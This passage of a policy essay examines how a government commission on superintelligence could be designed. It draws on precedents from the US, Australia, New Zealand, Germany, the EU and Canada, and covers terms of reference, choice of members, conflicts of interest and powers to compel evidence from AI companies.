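- What should the federal government's role be, what abilities does it need to build, and what can it do in an emergency in the meantime?
- What are the responsibilities of the companies that develop and deploy AI, and how should the government enforce them?
- How should companies, government agencies and allied countries share information about risks?
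- Which international agreements are most urgent, including with China?

These come much closer to the subject of superintelligence than the Warner and Rounds bill does. None of them is about when machines might surpass people, but the members would need at least a rough estimate to judge what is urgent. Baird does not say how many members there would be or who would appoint them, and does not mention subpoenas. The omission of subpoenas matters because companies hold most of the evidence about their unreleased models.

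Baird argues that AI has changed the threats facing the country so much that the existing machinery of government no longer fits them. She takes the warnings from AI companies as proof that the government has to act, and says the only open question is how. In her view, Congress is unprepared to decide that and is far from agreeing with the president. Commissions helped the government rethink its role when the threats changed suddenly after the Cold War and again after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Baird concludes that Congress should use a commission again.

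Baird gives the companies' warnings too much weight. She is right that it is unusual for an industry to ask for regulation, but an established company can gain from rules that smaller rivals would struggle to afford. Bessent has called the warnings alarmist. Kupor responded that any company which believes it cannot control its products should take its existing legal duties seriously. This is a fair challenge to the executives, but liability law mostly works after somebody has been harmed, and Baird is worried about harm too large for any court to remedy. The July break-in supports her claim better than anything the executives have said, because it happened regardless of their motives.

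Baird's example from the end of the Cold War is the Aspin–Brown commission, which reviewed the intelligence agencies and reported in 1996. Some in Congress thought the Central Intelligence Agency had lost its purpose when the Soviet Union collapsed. The commission recommended keeping the agency and turning the intelligence services towards newer threats such as international terrorism. She credits it with doing so years before most Americans understood how serious terrorism would become, which is good evidence that a commission can look ahead. But the report did not change the agencies enough. The September 11 attacks came five years later, and by her own account the agencies still had to learn to share information with one another.

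The 9/11 Commission is a weaker precedent for the speed Baird wants, because the quick plan came from a private group that needed nobody's permission. In April 2002 the Markle Foundation, a private charity she then ran, convened a task force on national security and information. Within six months it had a plan for sharing intelligence, and agencies started to adopt its recommendations. The 9/11 Commission absorbed these ideas over the next 20 months, and Congress later made them law. A foundation could convene a similar group on AI now, without waiting for Congress, although it could not compel a company to give evidence.

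Both commissions also dealt mainly with the government's own agencies. The president and Congress can reorganise an intelligence agency and order it to open its files, but an AI company can challenge an order in court, lobby against a bill and withhold test results as trade secrets. The precedents therefore support Baird most strongly on what the government should be able to do and how its agencies should share information. They are much less useful on the duties of private developers, and even less useful on an agreement that depends on China.

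Another difference is that the 9/11 Commission investigated an attack that everyone had seen and nobody wanted repeated. Members of an AI commission could examine the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents, agree on every detail, and still disagree about whether superintelligence is possible. Aspin–Brown is a partial counterexample, since it too had to judge a danger that lay mostly in the future. But terrorists had already killed many people by 1996, so the commission had only to see that the threat would grow, whereas nobody has yet built a superintelligence.

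Baird hoped that the work would start soon enough for the new Congress to be ready to regulate by spring. That was ambitious in October and is now unrealistic, because Congress has not yet passed a bill to create a commission, and even one that began on 1 January would not make its first report until the start of July.

### Legislating without a commission

Congress could skip the commission and have its existing committees, which already have staff and can summon witnesses, write a law now. If the next Congress passed the Warner and Rounds bill in January 2027, the final report would not arrive until February 2028, and lawmakers would start on a bill only after that. That is a long delay when the technology is changing so fast.

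Some of the possible rules are also fairly simple. Six companies have promised to hire outside auditors and adopt internal controls, and a committee could draft a bill that turns those promises into legal duties. It could also require companies to report breaches, which Clayton's group is already considering. Neither rule depends on when superintelligence will arrive. Baird accepts part of this argument, since she would require embedded independent reviewers and government safety reviews without waiting for the commission.

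On the larger questions, she replies that Congress does not know enough. It closed its own expert agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995, and a hurried law could easily require the wrong thing. Requiring an auditor does little good if nobody has decided what the auditor should look for or what result should stop a release. A commission could spend six months working on that with people who understand the systems. It might not recommend caution, though. The commission that advises Congress on China has called for a national programme to build general AI.

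The need for expertise is therefore a good reason to create a commission, but lack of consensus is a weaker one. Creating a commission by statute requires a vote in both houses and normally the president's signature, just as regulation does. Lawmakers who cannot agree on a rule may still agree to study one, and Warner and Rounds have shown that members of both parties will back a study of jobs. But even a unanimous report would not stop Trump from vetoing regulation, which he has continued to oppose through a year of serious incidents.

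Committees can at least investigate without his approval. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the Democratic majorities elected in November will investigate the technology companies' conduct over the past two years. Starting in January, committees could put Baird's questions to the same companies, with subpoenas if necessary, while members debate whether to create a commission.

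## Terms of reference: what the body is asked to decide

Baird listed four questions for a commission to answer, and the wording of such a list matters a great deal, because the members will usually have to assume an answer to anything that nobody asked them. People who want an AI inquiry have asked for four kinds of answer, which need different evidence:

- A forecast of whether something will happen, and when. The members need measurements of how fast AI systems have improved, records of how much work those systems do inside the laboratories, and predictions from people whose earlier predictions someone has checked.
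- A judgement of whether it would be good or bad. Economists and other specialists can estimate who would gain and who would lose. No witness can prove how much one person's gain should count against another's loss.
- A rule about what the law should allow. This takes a moral argument, and also evidence that an inspector could tell whether somebody had broken the rule.
- A plan for how government should organise itself. Most of the evidence is in the government's own files: who heard about the last incident, what powers they had and how long they took to use them.

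The blogger of 2011 wanted a forecast and a judgement, Harding wanted a rule, and Baird mostly wants rules and a plan.

### South Australia's royal commission

South Australia's royal commission on AI is meant to propose policies rather than establish who did what in the past, according to the Government of South Australia's *Royal Commission to examine artificial intelligence*. The premier, Peter Malinauskas, announced it on 10 August 2026, after meeting OpenAI, Anthropic and Apple on a trip to the United States. Its budget is up to A$3 million. InDaily's *SA govt spearheads AI Royal Commission as cost questioned* (2026) reports that he called the cost "chicken feed" compared with what AI might cost society. The commission began work on 1 October and must report by 1 July 2027.

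Iain Ross, the chair, is an economist and former Federal Court judge. He ran the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, for more than a decade, and before that he was a senior trade union official. Malinauskas told reporters he wanted Ross because the future of work was one of the royal commission's main subjects. Kate Pounder was the first chief executive of the Tech Council of Australia, which represents the technology industry, and has worked with OpenAI, according to *Royal Commission into Artificial Intelligence announced* (2026), from South Australia's Department of the Premier and Cabinet. Christopher Manning, a Stanford professor, is one of the most cited researchers in natural language processing, the field that produced chatbots. He is also a general partner at AIX Ventures, an investment firm, according to Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine.

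The law firm Piper Alderman summarised the terms of reference on Mondaq. The commissioners must examine seven subjects:

- productivity and economic growth
- the social benefits of AI, and how to protect people from its risks
- laws and policies to encourage its safe development and use
- jobs and working practices
- schools, vocational training and universities
- the use of AI to simplify regulation for businesses
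- public services, including health

They must also consider how AI affects trust and democracy, and whether innovation stays "human-centric". Their recommendations should account for the need for practical action "in the short to medium term", according to The Queenslander's *Former judge selected as nation-first AI probe boots up* (2026).

The commissioners may not examine matters that belong mainly to the federal government, including national security, cyber security, the stability of financial markets, critical national infrastructure and copyright. The terms do not mention data centres, which Information Age reports are out of scope.

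The commission's scope had shrunk since August. The government first promised an inquiry that would cover AI infrastructure, including its water and electricity use, and policies "that need to be managed nationally". Malinauskas was already playing down infrastructure that week, telling reporters that data centres were "simply an infrastructure play" and that the main question was how society used the technology. It is harder to explain why copyright was dropped, because he had said he hated the idea of AI taking over the creative industries, and his government expected those industries to give evidence. Musicians and writers can still tell the commissioners about lost work, but not about whether AI companies should pay to train on their songs and books.

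Neither the list of subjects nor the list of exclusions mentions superintelligence, so the commissioners could address it. They could ask what would happen to the state's clerks, lawyers and programmers if AI systems came to do nearly all of their work, and what schools should teach if that seemed likely. They could advise the state not to buy AI systems for its hospitals unless an independent evaluator had tested them. They could also decide that protecting people from risks includes preparing for systems that nobody can reliably control.

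The commissioners would find it much harder to say anything about the loss of control itself. The best recent evidence is the July break-in at Hugging Face, which was a cyber security incident. If they used it to argue that a future system might escape its makers, they would soon be discussing cyber security or national security, and both are excluded. The instruction to favour practical steps in the short to medium term also gives them little reason to study a machine that might be 15 years away. And because the terms ask for laws that "encourage" the technology's safe development, adoption and use, they can attach conditions to adoption but can't easily recommend against the technology.

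A good defence of these limits is that a state government can do little about national security or a laboratory in California. The federal parliament set up its own Joint Select Committee on AI ten days after Malinauskas's announcement (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, *From patchwork to playbook*, 2026). The opposition, which had proposed the committee, expected it to cover national security (Liberal Party of Australia, *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*). The committee has since made 46 recommendations, including evaluators inside frontier laboratories with "employee-like access" and deadlines for reporting incidents (Piper Alderman, *Australia's AI Inquiry*, 2026). On 10 November, before the committee's final report, the federal government announced that it would make safety and security requirements compulsory for frontier AI companies.

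The division still has a drawback. The same AI system might replace an office worker and break into a computer network, and a government deciding how quickly to adopt it should weigh both, but South Australia's commissioners can weigh only the first.

Ashton Hurn, the state's opposition leader, feared that the commission would ask many of the same questions as an earlier state parliamentary committee on AI. That committee had made 15 recommendations, including one for consistent national laws. The exclusions reduce the overlap on national law, but not on the other subjects. Hurn reasonably asked for an update on how many of the 15 the government had carried out, and the answer would also be useful evidence for the commissioners.

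### New Zealand's commission on genetic modification

In 2000, when New Zealanders were arguing bitterly about genetically modified crops and food, their government asked a royal commission a more open question. The warrant, published in the New Zealand Gazette as *Royal Commission on Genetic Modification*, appointed a former chief justice, Sir Thomas Eichelbaum, along with a doctor, a scientist and an Anglican bishop. They had to report on the country's strategic options, the outcomes that might follow from the "application or avoidance" of genetic modification, and whether the law was adequate (minister's announcement, in Scoop's *Royal Commission On Genetic Modification*).

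Because the terms of reference included the word "avoidance", the commissioners were free to recommend that New Zealand do without the technology. They considered this and explicitly rejected it, along with unrestricted use. New Zealand's Ministry for the Environment gives the main theme of their report as "preserving opportunities", meaning that the country should go ahead, but cautiously. Opponents of genetic modification disliked this advice, but they could not fairly complain, as opponents of AI in South Australia could, that the terms of reference had excluded their preferred answer.

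The Green Party had persuaded the government to name genetically engineered food in the terms. It wanted five commissioners when the environment minister, Marian Hobbs, was considering three, and it accepted four as a compromise (Green Party, 2000). Pockley (2000) reported in *Nature* that the commission could call and cross-examine witnesses. It heard about 400 people in more than three months of formal hearings, according to Scoop's *About the Royal Commission on Genetic Modification*.

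A question about strategic options tends to produce a compromise. A compromise suited genetic modification, because regulators could approve one crop and refuse another. It is harder to imagine one on superintelligence, since a country either permits its development or does not. Tarassenko's proposal suggests one possibility, allowing systems that are superhuman at a single task and restricting those that are superhuman at most tasks.

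The government was more cautious than its commission. After the report came out in July 2001, Parliament barred applications to release genetically modified organisms until October 2003, and then allowed releases under conditions. Although the commission had preserved the opportunity to grow genetically modified crops, nobody grew one commercially in New Zealand for at least two decades afterwards.

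### Whether development should wait for the report

New Zealand also asked its scientists to pause field tests and releases. In June 2000 the main organisations likely to apply for approval agreed to a voluntary moratorium until the commission had reported and the government had considered its findings, according to Scoop's *Moratorium On Genetic Modification*. A test could still go ahead if it had a medical purpose or offered very substantial benefits, such as a way to control possums, a serious pest there. Tests of limited benefit, such as growing seed only for use overseas, had to stop. The government told the public, in answers published by Scoop, that the moratorium was meant to preserve the country's choices.

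Greenpeace thought the exemptions defeated the purpose of the moratorium. Its *Voluntary Moratorium on GE* (2000) called it a contradiction to hold a national debate on the risks of field trials while allowing some to continue. The objection has some force, because a modified plant that spreads from a trial may be impossible to recall. The government responded by requiring researchers to contain the organisms, remove anything that could reproduce, and dispose of what was left when the trial ended.

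Several conditions made this moratorium workable. Anyone who wanted to run a field test in New Zealand already needed a regulator's permission, and the major applicants were few enough for the minister to reach an agreement with them. The wait was also short. Hobbs (2000), in *Royal Commision Into GM*, gave the commission 12 months because a longer inquiry might be "overtaken by new developments in the technology", though the commission ended up taking a little over 14.

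South Australia has promised that its commission will not delay any state regulation or policy on AI. This differs from what New Zealand did but does not conflict with it, since a government could pause a technology and continue writing rules for it. The promise is sensible because ministers sometimes use an inquiry as a reason to do nothing. But it also lets the government settle matters that the commissioners are still studying. The government signed a memorandum with OpenAI, aimed at attracting investment and spreading the benefits of AI across the state, before it had written the terms of reference.

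Members of a New South Wales parliamentary inquiry voted 6–1 to remove a recommendation to halt approvals of new data centres until "all social and environmental harms can be fully understood", according to CNA's *Australia data centre inquiry finds inadequate checks, stops short of moratorium*. Only the chair, Abigail Boyd of the Greens, voted to keep it. Whatever the merits of a pause, that condition for ending it was a poor one, because nobody fully understands all the harms of anything. New Zealand's moratorium, by contrast, ended with an event that everyone would recognise.

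The case for waiting is stronger for superintelligence than for modified crops in one respect, because losing control of such a machine could be much harder to reverse than the escape of a modified plant. But a government with no leading AI laboratories in its country can usefully pause only what it controls. For example, it could keep AI agents from making unsupervised decisions about welfare payments or policing until its inquiry had reported.

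### The US-China commission and the race to general AI

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 as a permanent body to report every year on how the economic relationship with China affects American national security. In November 2024 its members recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. They defined this as AI that is at least as capable as people in every kind of thinking and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. This definition is very close to Good's 1965 description of an ultraintelligent machine.

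The recommendation depends on a forecast that somebody can build such a machine soon enough for a race to matter, and on a judgement that the world would be better off if the United States built it first. Congress had not asked the commission for a general inquiry into either. The mandate also did not require the members to find out whether the Americans who won the race could control what they had built. Members of a body whose job is to watch a rival will naturally see a powerful new technology as something that one side will get first, and a proposal that nobody should build it yet will seem outside their task.

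The mandate only partly explains the commission's call for a race to general AI. The members could have recommended talks with Beijing on limits binding both countries, because an agreement with China is part of the relationship they study, and the United States has often signed arms treaties with its rivals. The commission had also reported on competition with China for more than twenty years without asking for such a race. The National Security Commission on AI was just as worried about China when it finished in 2021, and it asked for much more spending on AI but not for a programme of this kind.

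By 2024, chatbots had made general AI seem much closer, and some members were probably readier than others to believe it was. So the mandate explains why the members thought in terms of a race, but not why they thought the race had begun. It better explains why they left out the dangers that both countries would face if either built general AI. Congress could correct that by adding one sentence to the mandate, requiring the commission to report on those dangers.

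### Rewriting the two questions of 2011

The blogger's two questions were whether the Singularity was likely within 35 years and whether its effects would be good or bad. A committee would struggle to answer either question as written, though both are natural to ask.

The first problem with the forecast is that people do not agree on what would count as a "Singularity". Suppose that by 2040 AI systems do most scientific research, but progress is steady and people can more or less follow it. A believer and a sceptic could still disagree about whether the Singularity had arrived. "Likely" is also vague, since it could mean a chance of 51% or of 95%. And a single period of 35 years leaves out what a minister most needs to know, which is when the Singularity would come. The committee would answer "yes" whether it expected a Singularity in 2029 or in 2045, but a government today would have three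 years to prepare for the first and 19 for the second.

A committee asked whether AI will be good or bad has to give one verdict on effects that will fall on different people. AI might cure diseases and put millions out of work in the same decade. The effects will also depend on what governments do, which is what the committee is supposed to advise on. Since the Singularity is by definition hard to see past, no witness can offer much evidence about what comes after it.

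A body could report on these questions instead:

1. How likely is it that, by the end of 2028, 2031, 2036 and 2046, AI systems will complete without human help the AI research projects that now take a team of specialists six months? How widely do informed people disagree, and why?
2. If AI systems could do this, how much faster would AI improve, and how far would shortages of chips, electricity or time for experiments hold it back?
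3. What could we observe in the next two years that should raise or lower these estimates?
4. Suppose that AI systems can do most office and research work by 2031, or alternatively by 2041. Who would gain and who would lose in the following five years under present laws, and which losses could no later government reverse?
5. What test results should prevent a company from selling an AI system in this country, or from developing it further here?
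6. If a system failed such a test tomorrow, which minister could act within a week, and with what powers?

The first three questions replace the blogger's forecast with things people could check. The second covers the pace of each round of improvement, which is missing from Good's argument. The fourth replaces the good-or-bad question, and it begins with "suppose" so that members can answer it even if they never agree on the forecast. The last two go beyond what the blogger asked, because a government that received only a forecast would still have to decide what to do about it.

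These terms should not exclude national security or cyber security, though the members might need to hear some of that evidence in private. They should set a deadline of about a year, for the reason Hobbs gave in 2000. They should require the members to state how small a chance of an irreversible loss would still justify acting. Otherwise, if the report puts the chance by 2031 at 10%, ministers may read that as a "no".

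## Choosing the members

Two panels could work through the same six questions and give ministers opposite advice. Members cannot measure how small a chance of an irreversible loss would justify acting. Even the forecasts are close to what the political scientist Giandomenico Majone calls "trans-scientific" questions, which people can state in scientific language but cannot settle through science. *Pratiques discursives et savoir social* (Scala, 1997) applies his term to the questions that reproductive technology raised in Canada. Members have to answer such questions partly from their own judgement, so the minister who picks the members has a good deal of influence over the result.

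### Judges, specialists and the public

Canada had appointed more than 450 royal commissions by 1997, and Scala describes how their usual membership changed. Before the 1930s, a commission was small and worked like a court, often with a judge as commissioner and lawyers as counsel, and it based its report on witness testimony. Judges know how to test evidence, and the public tends to trust them. Governments still like to appoint them as chairs, as South Australia and New Zealand did. But cross-examination works best on eyewitnesses, and an inquiry into superintelligence would not have any.

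The Rowell–Sirois commission on relations between Canada's federal government and its provinces, which Scala dates to 1939, gave social scientists a much larger role. Later commissions on big economic questions hired hundreds of researchers and paid less attention to public hearings. The commissions gained knowledge, but Scala objects that this leaves citizens as onlookers. Boivin (2008), in *De la scientificité dans les processus de prise de décision politique*, cites her later argument that experts can turn a question of wide social importance into a narrow technical one. That is the main risk of appointing a scientist as chair. A philosopher such as Mary Warnock is better placed to separate a moral disagreement from a factual one, but has to learn the science from other people.

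Ordinary people can also contribute without being members. Thomas Berger, a judge who examined plans for a pipeline through northern Canada in the 1970s, held two sets of hearings. Lawyers cross-examined experts at the formal hearings, while people in northern communities spoke in their own words at the others, without cross-examination. The government also paid for environmental and Indigenous groups to do their own research before they testified. Scala thinks this worked well, though she partly credits Berger himself.

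Hearings like these would help an AI inquiry understand job losses, which people can describe from experience. They would help less with superintelligence, where lay people are more useful as members than as witnesses. Lay people can't predict how fast AI will improve, but they have as much authority as an engineer to judge whether new medicines are worth a 2% chance of catastrophe.

### Legislators and experts in Germany

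Outside experts have no party line to follow, but they can't vote when parliament takes up the report. The Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, combined 19 legislators with 19 experts on its Study Commission on AI, which worked from 2018 to 2020. According to INPUT Consulting (2020), they held 94 meetings, nearly one a week, either together or in smaller project groups.

The parties divided up the experts as well as the legislators. The Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* lists the computer scientist Katharina Zweig under the Left Party, for example, and her colleague Hannah Bast under the Greens. Even a small party had somebody it trusted to explain the technology, and had little reason to complain afterwards that the experts had ignored it. The drawback is that a concern may go unraised if no party has adopted it, and superintelligence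 was probably such a concern in 2018.

The members disagreed more on some subjects than on others. The group on mobility agreed on joint recommendations, according to the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Mobilität“* (2020). The group on the economy did not reach full agreement. A footnote in the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“* (2019) records that a minority wanted public money to support only AI that serves the common good, rather than AI in general. This dispute concerned the purpose of the whole policy. René Röspel, who spoke for the Social Democrats on the commission, said that the 38 members had debated, analysed and sometimes argued (SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* (2020)).

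They finished with a report of about 800 pages. Bitkom (2020), the German digital industry's association, praised it as a lasting reference work, but Hoffmann (2020), in *Nicht besonders clever*, wrote that the commission had found no convincing answers on AI and journalism. Both could be right, because a panel that has to satisfy every party will find it easier to describe a field thoroughly than to tell ministers which of two policies to choose.

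Having legislators as members did not guarantee that ministers would listen. In April 2020, while the commission was still sitting, some members of the Bundestag pressed the government to adopt its recommendations at once. They feared that ministers would otherwise make commitments for the country that harmed the public interest (Bundestag 2020).

### Companies on the European expert group

The European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union, gave companies a much larger place when it appointed 52 people to its High-Level Expert Group on AI in 2018. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta count 23 members from companies such as Google, Airbus and IBM, or 26, half the group, with lobbying associations included. They count only four ethics experts, and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights. The chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, sat on the supervisory board of the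 software company SAP, which also had an employee in the group.

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was one of the four ethicists. He and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were to define "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They held workshops and settled on several, including research on autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, automated facial recognition and AI systems that hide what they are. Metzinger says that industry members then pushed to delete the term throughout the document. The guidelines that the group published in April 2019 contain neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable". In them, the group asks developers to weigh "tensions" between principles and document the result. In his slides for a European Parliament event that March, Metzinger (2019) objected that sometimes no trade-off is ethically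 acceptable.

His account has some support. Ursula Pachl, who represented European consumer organisations in the group, also said that industry members had played down the risks. She said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the lobbying association Digitaleurope, had made sure that the term disappeared. Haggstrom (2019), who had helped Metzinger draft some passages that the group did not use, shared his disappointment, but he was not a member and could not report on what happened in the meetings.

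Bonefeld-Dahl declined to answer when Klöver and Fanta asked her about Pachl's charge. In her public statement, she called the guidelines a breakthrough and the work of "a very diverse multi-stakeholder group" (DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019)). The group was diverse, but half of its members came from the industry whose products they were discussing, so its diversity does not answer the complaint.

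A better defence of the companies is that the guidelines were good. Klöver and Fanta, who are otherwise critical, found them remarkably concrete, and people who build AI systems probably helped with that. Metzinger himself called them a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best in the world on the subject (extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*). Access Now, a digital rights group with a member on the panel, supported the values in the guidelines but called them only a first step (Access Now's *Laying down the law on AI*).

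The guidelines were voluntary, so their effect on later law matters more than their wording. In June 2019 the same group recommended that Europe regulate AI according to risk, as Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence* reported. The EU's AI Act of 2024 follows that approach. It also revives much of what Metzinger had wanted. It bans social scoring, tightly limits live facial recognition by the police in public places, and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine. It does not cover military systems.

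This suggests that companies had more power over a small drafting group than over a legislature, but it does not prove that the experts caused the law. Two ethicists from the group complained in 2020 that the Commission's plans for legislation had ignored its own experts (Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*), and the final text also reflects years of bargaining between governments and the European Parliament. A government that wants firms to help write technical guidance can give them seats, as long as another body decides what to forbid.

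### The dismissals in Canada

A coalition led by feminist organisations and researchers began campaigning in 1987 for a Canadian inquiry into new reproductive technologies. It gave the government a draft mandate and a list of about forty possible commissioners. The government appointed the Royal Commission on New Reproductive Technologies in October 1989 but chose nobody from the list, according to Maureen McTeer's *The Federal Royal Commission on New Reproductive Technologies*. McTeer is not a neutral source, because she was one of the commissioners whom the government later dismissed.

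Patricia Baird, a paediatrician and geneticist, chaired the Royal Commission on New Reproductive Technologies. In Scala's account, the seven original commissioners were divided between optimists about the technology, who mainly wanted to decide how the law should regulate it, and pessimists, who first wanted to discuss whether it was a good idea at all. Scala counts Baird among the optimists. The commission's *Mandate* required members to consider the social, ethical, health, research, legal and economic implications and to recommend policies and safeguards, which allowed both approaches.

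They also fought over who was in charge. The commissioners shared responsibility for decisions and were supposed to vote on them, but Patricia Baird made several alone. Four of them (McTeer, Bruce Hatfield, Martin Hébert and Louise Vandelac) worried about delays and a lack of direction in the research. According to Boivin, they never received a full research plan with the researchers' names, budgets and deadlines. In June 1990 they complained in writing to Paul Tellier, the country's most senior civil servant.

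The four were a majority of the seven commissioners. According to Boivin, two months after their complaint the government transferred their powers to the chair and, on the same day, appointed two more commissioners, which left the four a minority on a commission of nine. Saulnier's *Mapping Feminist Discourse from Resistance to Regulation* (1996) dates the new appointments to December 1991. On 7 December 1991 the four asked the Federal Court to restore their powers, and ten days later the government dismissed them. Hébert, a lawyer, explained that the dismissal had made them ordinary citizens, who could no longer pursue the case.

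The dismissals damaged the commission's standing with the people who had asked for it. According to Saulnier's chronology, women's groups started a boycott in February 1992. The Canadian Labour Congress (1992), the main federation of trade unions, urged Prime Minister Brian Mulroney to disband the commission immediately because his government had interfered in it. A federation representing 15,000 social scientists repeatedly asked for the list of research contracts and never got it. The final report appeared in November 1993, about two years after the original deadline. Vandelac called it botched work full of half-truths.

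But the report kept some of its value. The British Columbia Civil Liberties Association praised the "enormous range of information" behind it (*On reproductive technologies*), and a parliamentary committee called Patricia Baird as its only witness one day in June 2001 (House of Commons of Canada (2001)). The remaining commissioners also took up some feminist demands, recommending that single women and lesbians have equal access to treatment and that women hold at least half the seats on a new regulatory agency.

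The outright opponents of the technology had little influence on the report, and Scala attributes this partly to the dismissals. After December 1991, nobody on the commission argued their case. She adds that some opponents had been too absolute, and that their arguments conflicted with what infertile women told the commission. They might have lost anyway, but nobody can know because the government removed them before the end. Their supporters therefore had no reason to accept the result.

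A prime minister could avoid this kind of fight by choosing members who already agree on the basics. The panel would work faster, but it would be assuming an answer to whether to go ahead. Much of the Canadian quarrel was about procedure, and better rules could have prevented that part. The full membership should control the research budget, any member should be able to see every contract, and the government should not be able to remove or add members because of a disagreement.

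### Eric Schmidt's investments

A member may also have money at stake. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the US National Security Commission on AI. Five months after his appointment, he invested in Beacon, a company that uses AI in freight logistics, and he made several other direct investments in AI start-ups before the commission ended. CNBC reported this in October 2022, in an article that Newsio (2022) republished.

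CNBC found no sign that Schmidt had broken any law or ethics rule. The commission was meant to bring in people from industry, and its members also included the head of Oracle and Andy Jassy, then head of Amazon's cloud business. Walter Shaub, an ethics specialist at a watchdog group, nevertheless called the arrangement "absolutely a conflict of interest". According to The Denver Gazette, he considered it technically legal but wrong.

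The rules on conflicts of interest were weak. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires a fair balance of viewpoints on an advisory body but does not stop an investor from sitting on one. In 2010 the House of Representatives passed a bill to keep people with conflicts of interest off such bodies, but it died in the Senate. Schmidt did have to disclose his finances to the government. EPIC, a privacy group, says his disclosure ran to 38 pages, far more than those of his fellow members. When someone requested it under freedom of information law, the government withheld all of it, so only officials could check it for conflicts.

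In December 2022, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the defence secretary about reports that Schmidt had used the commission and a Pentagon advisory board to further his own financial interests (Warren (2022)). Her office pointed out in a press release that companies he had invested in held multimillion-dollar defence contracts, and that the commission had called for much more federal spending on AI (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2022)).

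This is not strong evidence that his investments changed the commission's advice, because a body worried about China would probably have asked for more spending under any chair. One of his investments is even evidence against the idea. The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China’s AI Industry* counts a $17 million investment by his foundation in 2019 among his links to China's AI industry, made while he was publicly warning about that industry. But readers of the commission's report could not check any of this, which is reason enough for a stricter rule.

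Schmidt's influence also outlasted the commission. In 2021 he co-founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that grew out of the commission, and in 2025 he was still its chair and main funder, according to Fortune (2025). A rule that applied only while an inquiry was running would not cover this kind of influence.

The conflict-of-interest rule in the Warner and Rounds bill would have excluded Schmidt and probably Jassy. A milder rule would require members to disclose all their investments publicly and bar them from making new ones in AI until the report is out. The inquiry would lose very little under this rule, because Schmidt would have known just as much about AI without shares in Beacon.

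### Finding members for an inquiry into superintelligence

The people who know most about unreleased AI models work for the companies that build them, and professors are not always independent either. One of South Australia's commissioners is both a Stanford professor and a partner in an investment firm. Metzinger, who wanted to move the debate about AI ethics from companies to universities, also warned that technology firms were funding academic research to delay regulation (Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019)). If he is right, moving the debate would also require public money.

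An inquiry can consult the companies' chief executives, as Tarassenko suggested, and so use the companies' knowledge without giving them a vote. The panel would still need a few members or staff who could tell when an answer was incomplete. Former laboratory employees would suit this role if they had sold their shares and their old employers had released them from any confidentiality agreement. The four people suggested in 2011 might have been free of such ties, but they lacked inside knowledge.

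Experts also disagree about whether superintelligence is a real prospect, and keeping companies out would not resolve that. The European group had this argument in 2019. Metzinger and others had drafted a section on long-term risks, including AI systems that might become so intelligent that they escaped human control. Metzinger thought this very unlikely but worth mentioning. According to Klöver and Fanta, the objections came in particular from Virginia Dignum, an AI ethicist, and Luciano Floridi, a philosopher, who threatened to leave the group unless the section came out. The group removed it, leaving only a footnote. Dignum and Floridi were both academics, so a ban on company members would not have saved the section.

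The sociologist Philippe Roqueplo, whom Boivin cites, argues that experts become more subjective as the stakes seem higher to them. The Canadian case illustrates this but does not prove it. Still, the worry is plausible for superintelligence. Even without a financial interest, someone who expects human extinction will find it hard to treat the question as open, and so will someone who has spent years calling the idea science fiction.

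A minister might therefore appoint a chair who has taken no public position, two or three members who think superintelligence could come soon, and as many who doubt it. Economists, lawyers and lay people would hold the other seats, so that neither camp could win a vote alone. Each member should accept before joining that either side might be right. Anyone who would resign if the report discussed superintelligence should give evidence instead. Members who still disagreed at the end could each sign a statement of their view, with reasons. Signed statements would be more useful to a minister than the European footnote, in which "some of us" take such risks seriously and "many others" find them unrealistic, but nobody is named.

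## Getting evidence from companies and officials

An inquiry's members will know little about unreleased AI models unless the companies that own them cooperate. They will also need government files, which officials do not always want to share. An inquiry usually starts by requesting evidence and uses its legal powers, if it has any, only when people refuse.

A committee normally begins with an open call for written evidence by a set date. This takes little effort and may bring in people the members have never heard of, but nobody has to reply, and those who do can leave out whatever hurts their case. The members then invite some witnesses to answer questions in public. Between hearings, they can write letters. In her September letter to the AI minister, Chi Onwurah of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee also asked what companies had to report after an incident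 like the Hugging Face break-in, and how much confidence he had in their testing before release. She gave him two weeks to reply and said she intended to publish his answer.

If somebody declines to give evidence, a body with legal powers can summon them or order them to hand over documents. It may take evidence in private when an answer would reveal a trade secret or a weakness that hackers could exploit. It can also send experts into a laboratory or have them test a model. An inquiry into superintelligence would gain most from testing, because a company chooses which of its own tests to describe. The testers would still depend on the company to give them its newest model and switch off any safeguards that might hide what the model can do.

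### What British law allows

An inquiry under the Inquiries Act 2005 has the strongest powers in Britain. Section 21 lets the chair order people to give evidence, hand over documents, or produce any other thing they control for inspection or testing. A chair might use that last power to demand access to an AI model, though the company would probably argue that Parliament meant only physical objects.

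Anyone who disobeys the order without a reasonable excuse, or deliberately destroys relevant documents, commits an offence. The maximum fine of £1,000 is too small to deter an AI company, but a court can also send the person to prison. The chair can also ask the High Court to enforce the order. Witnesses may withhold anything they could withhold in a civil court, such as legal advice. Commercial secrecy alone does not justify a refusal, although the chair can stop the inquiry from publishing sensitive material.

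Inquiries can use these powers against the government too. In 2023 the Cabinet Office went to court to avoid giving the Covid-19 inquiry Boris Johnson's unedited WhatsApp messages, because it considered many of them irrelevant. The judges ruled that the inquiry's chair could demand the messages and decide for herself which were relevant.

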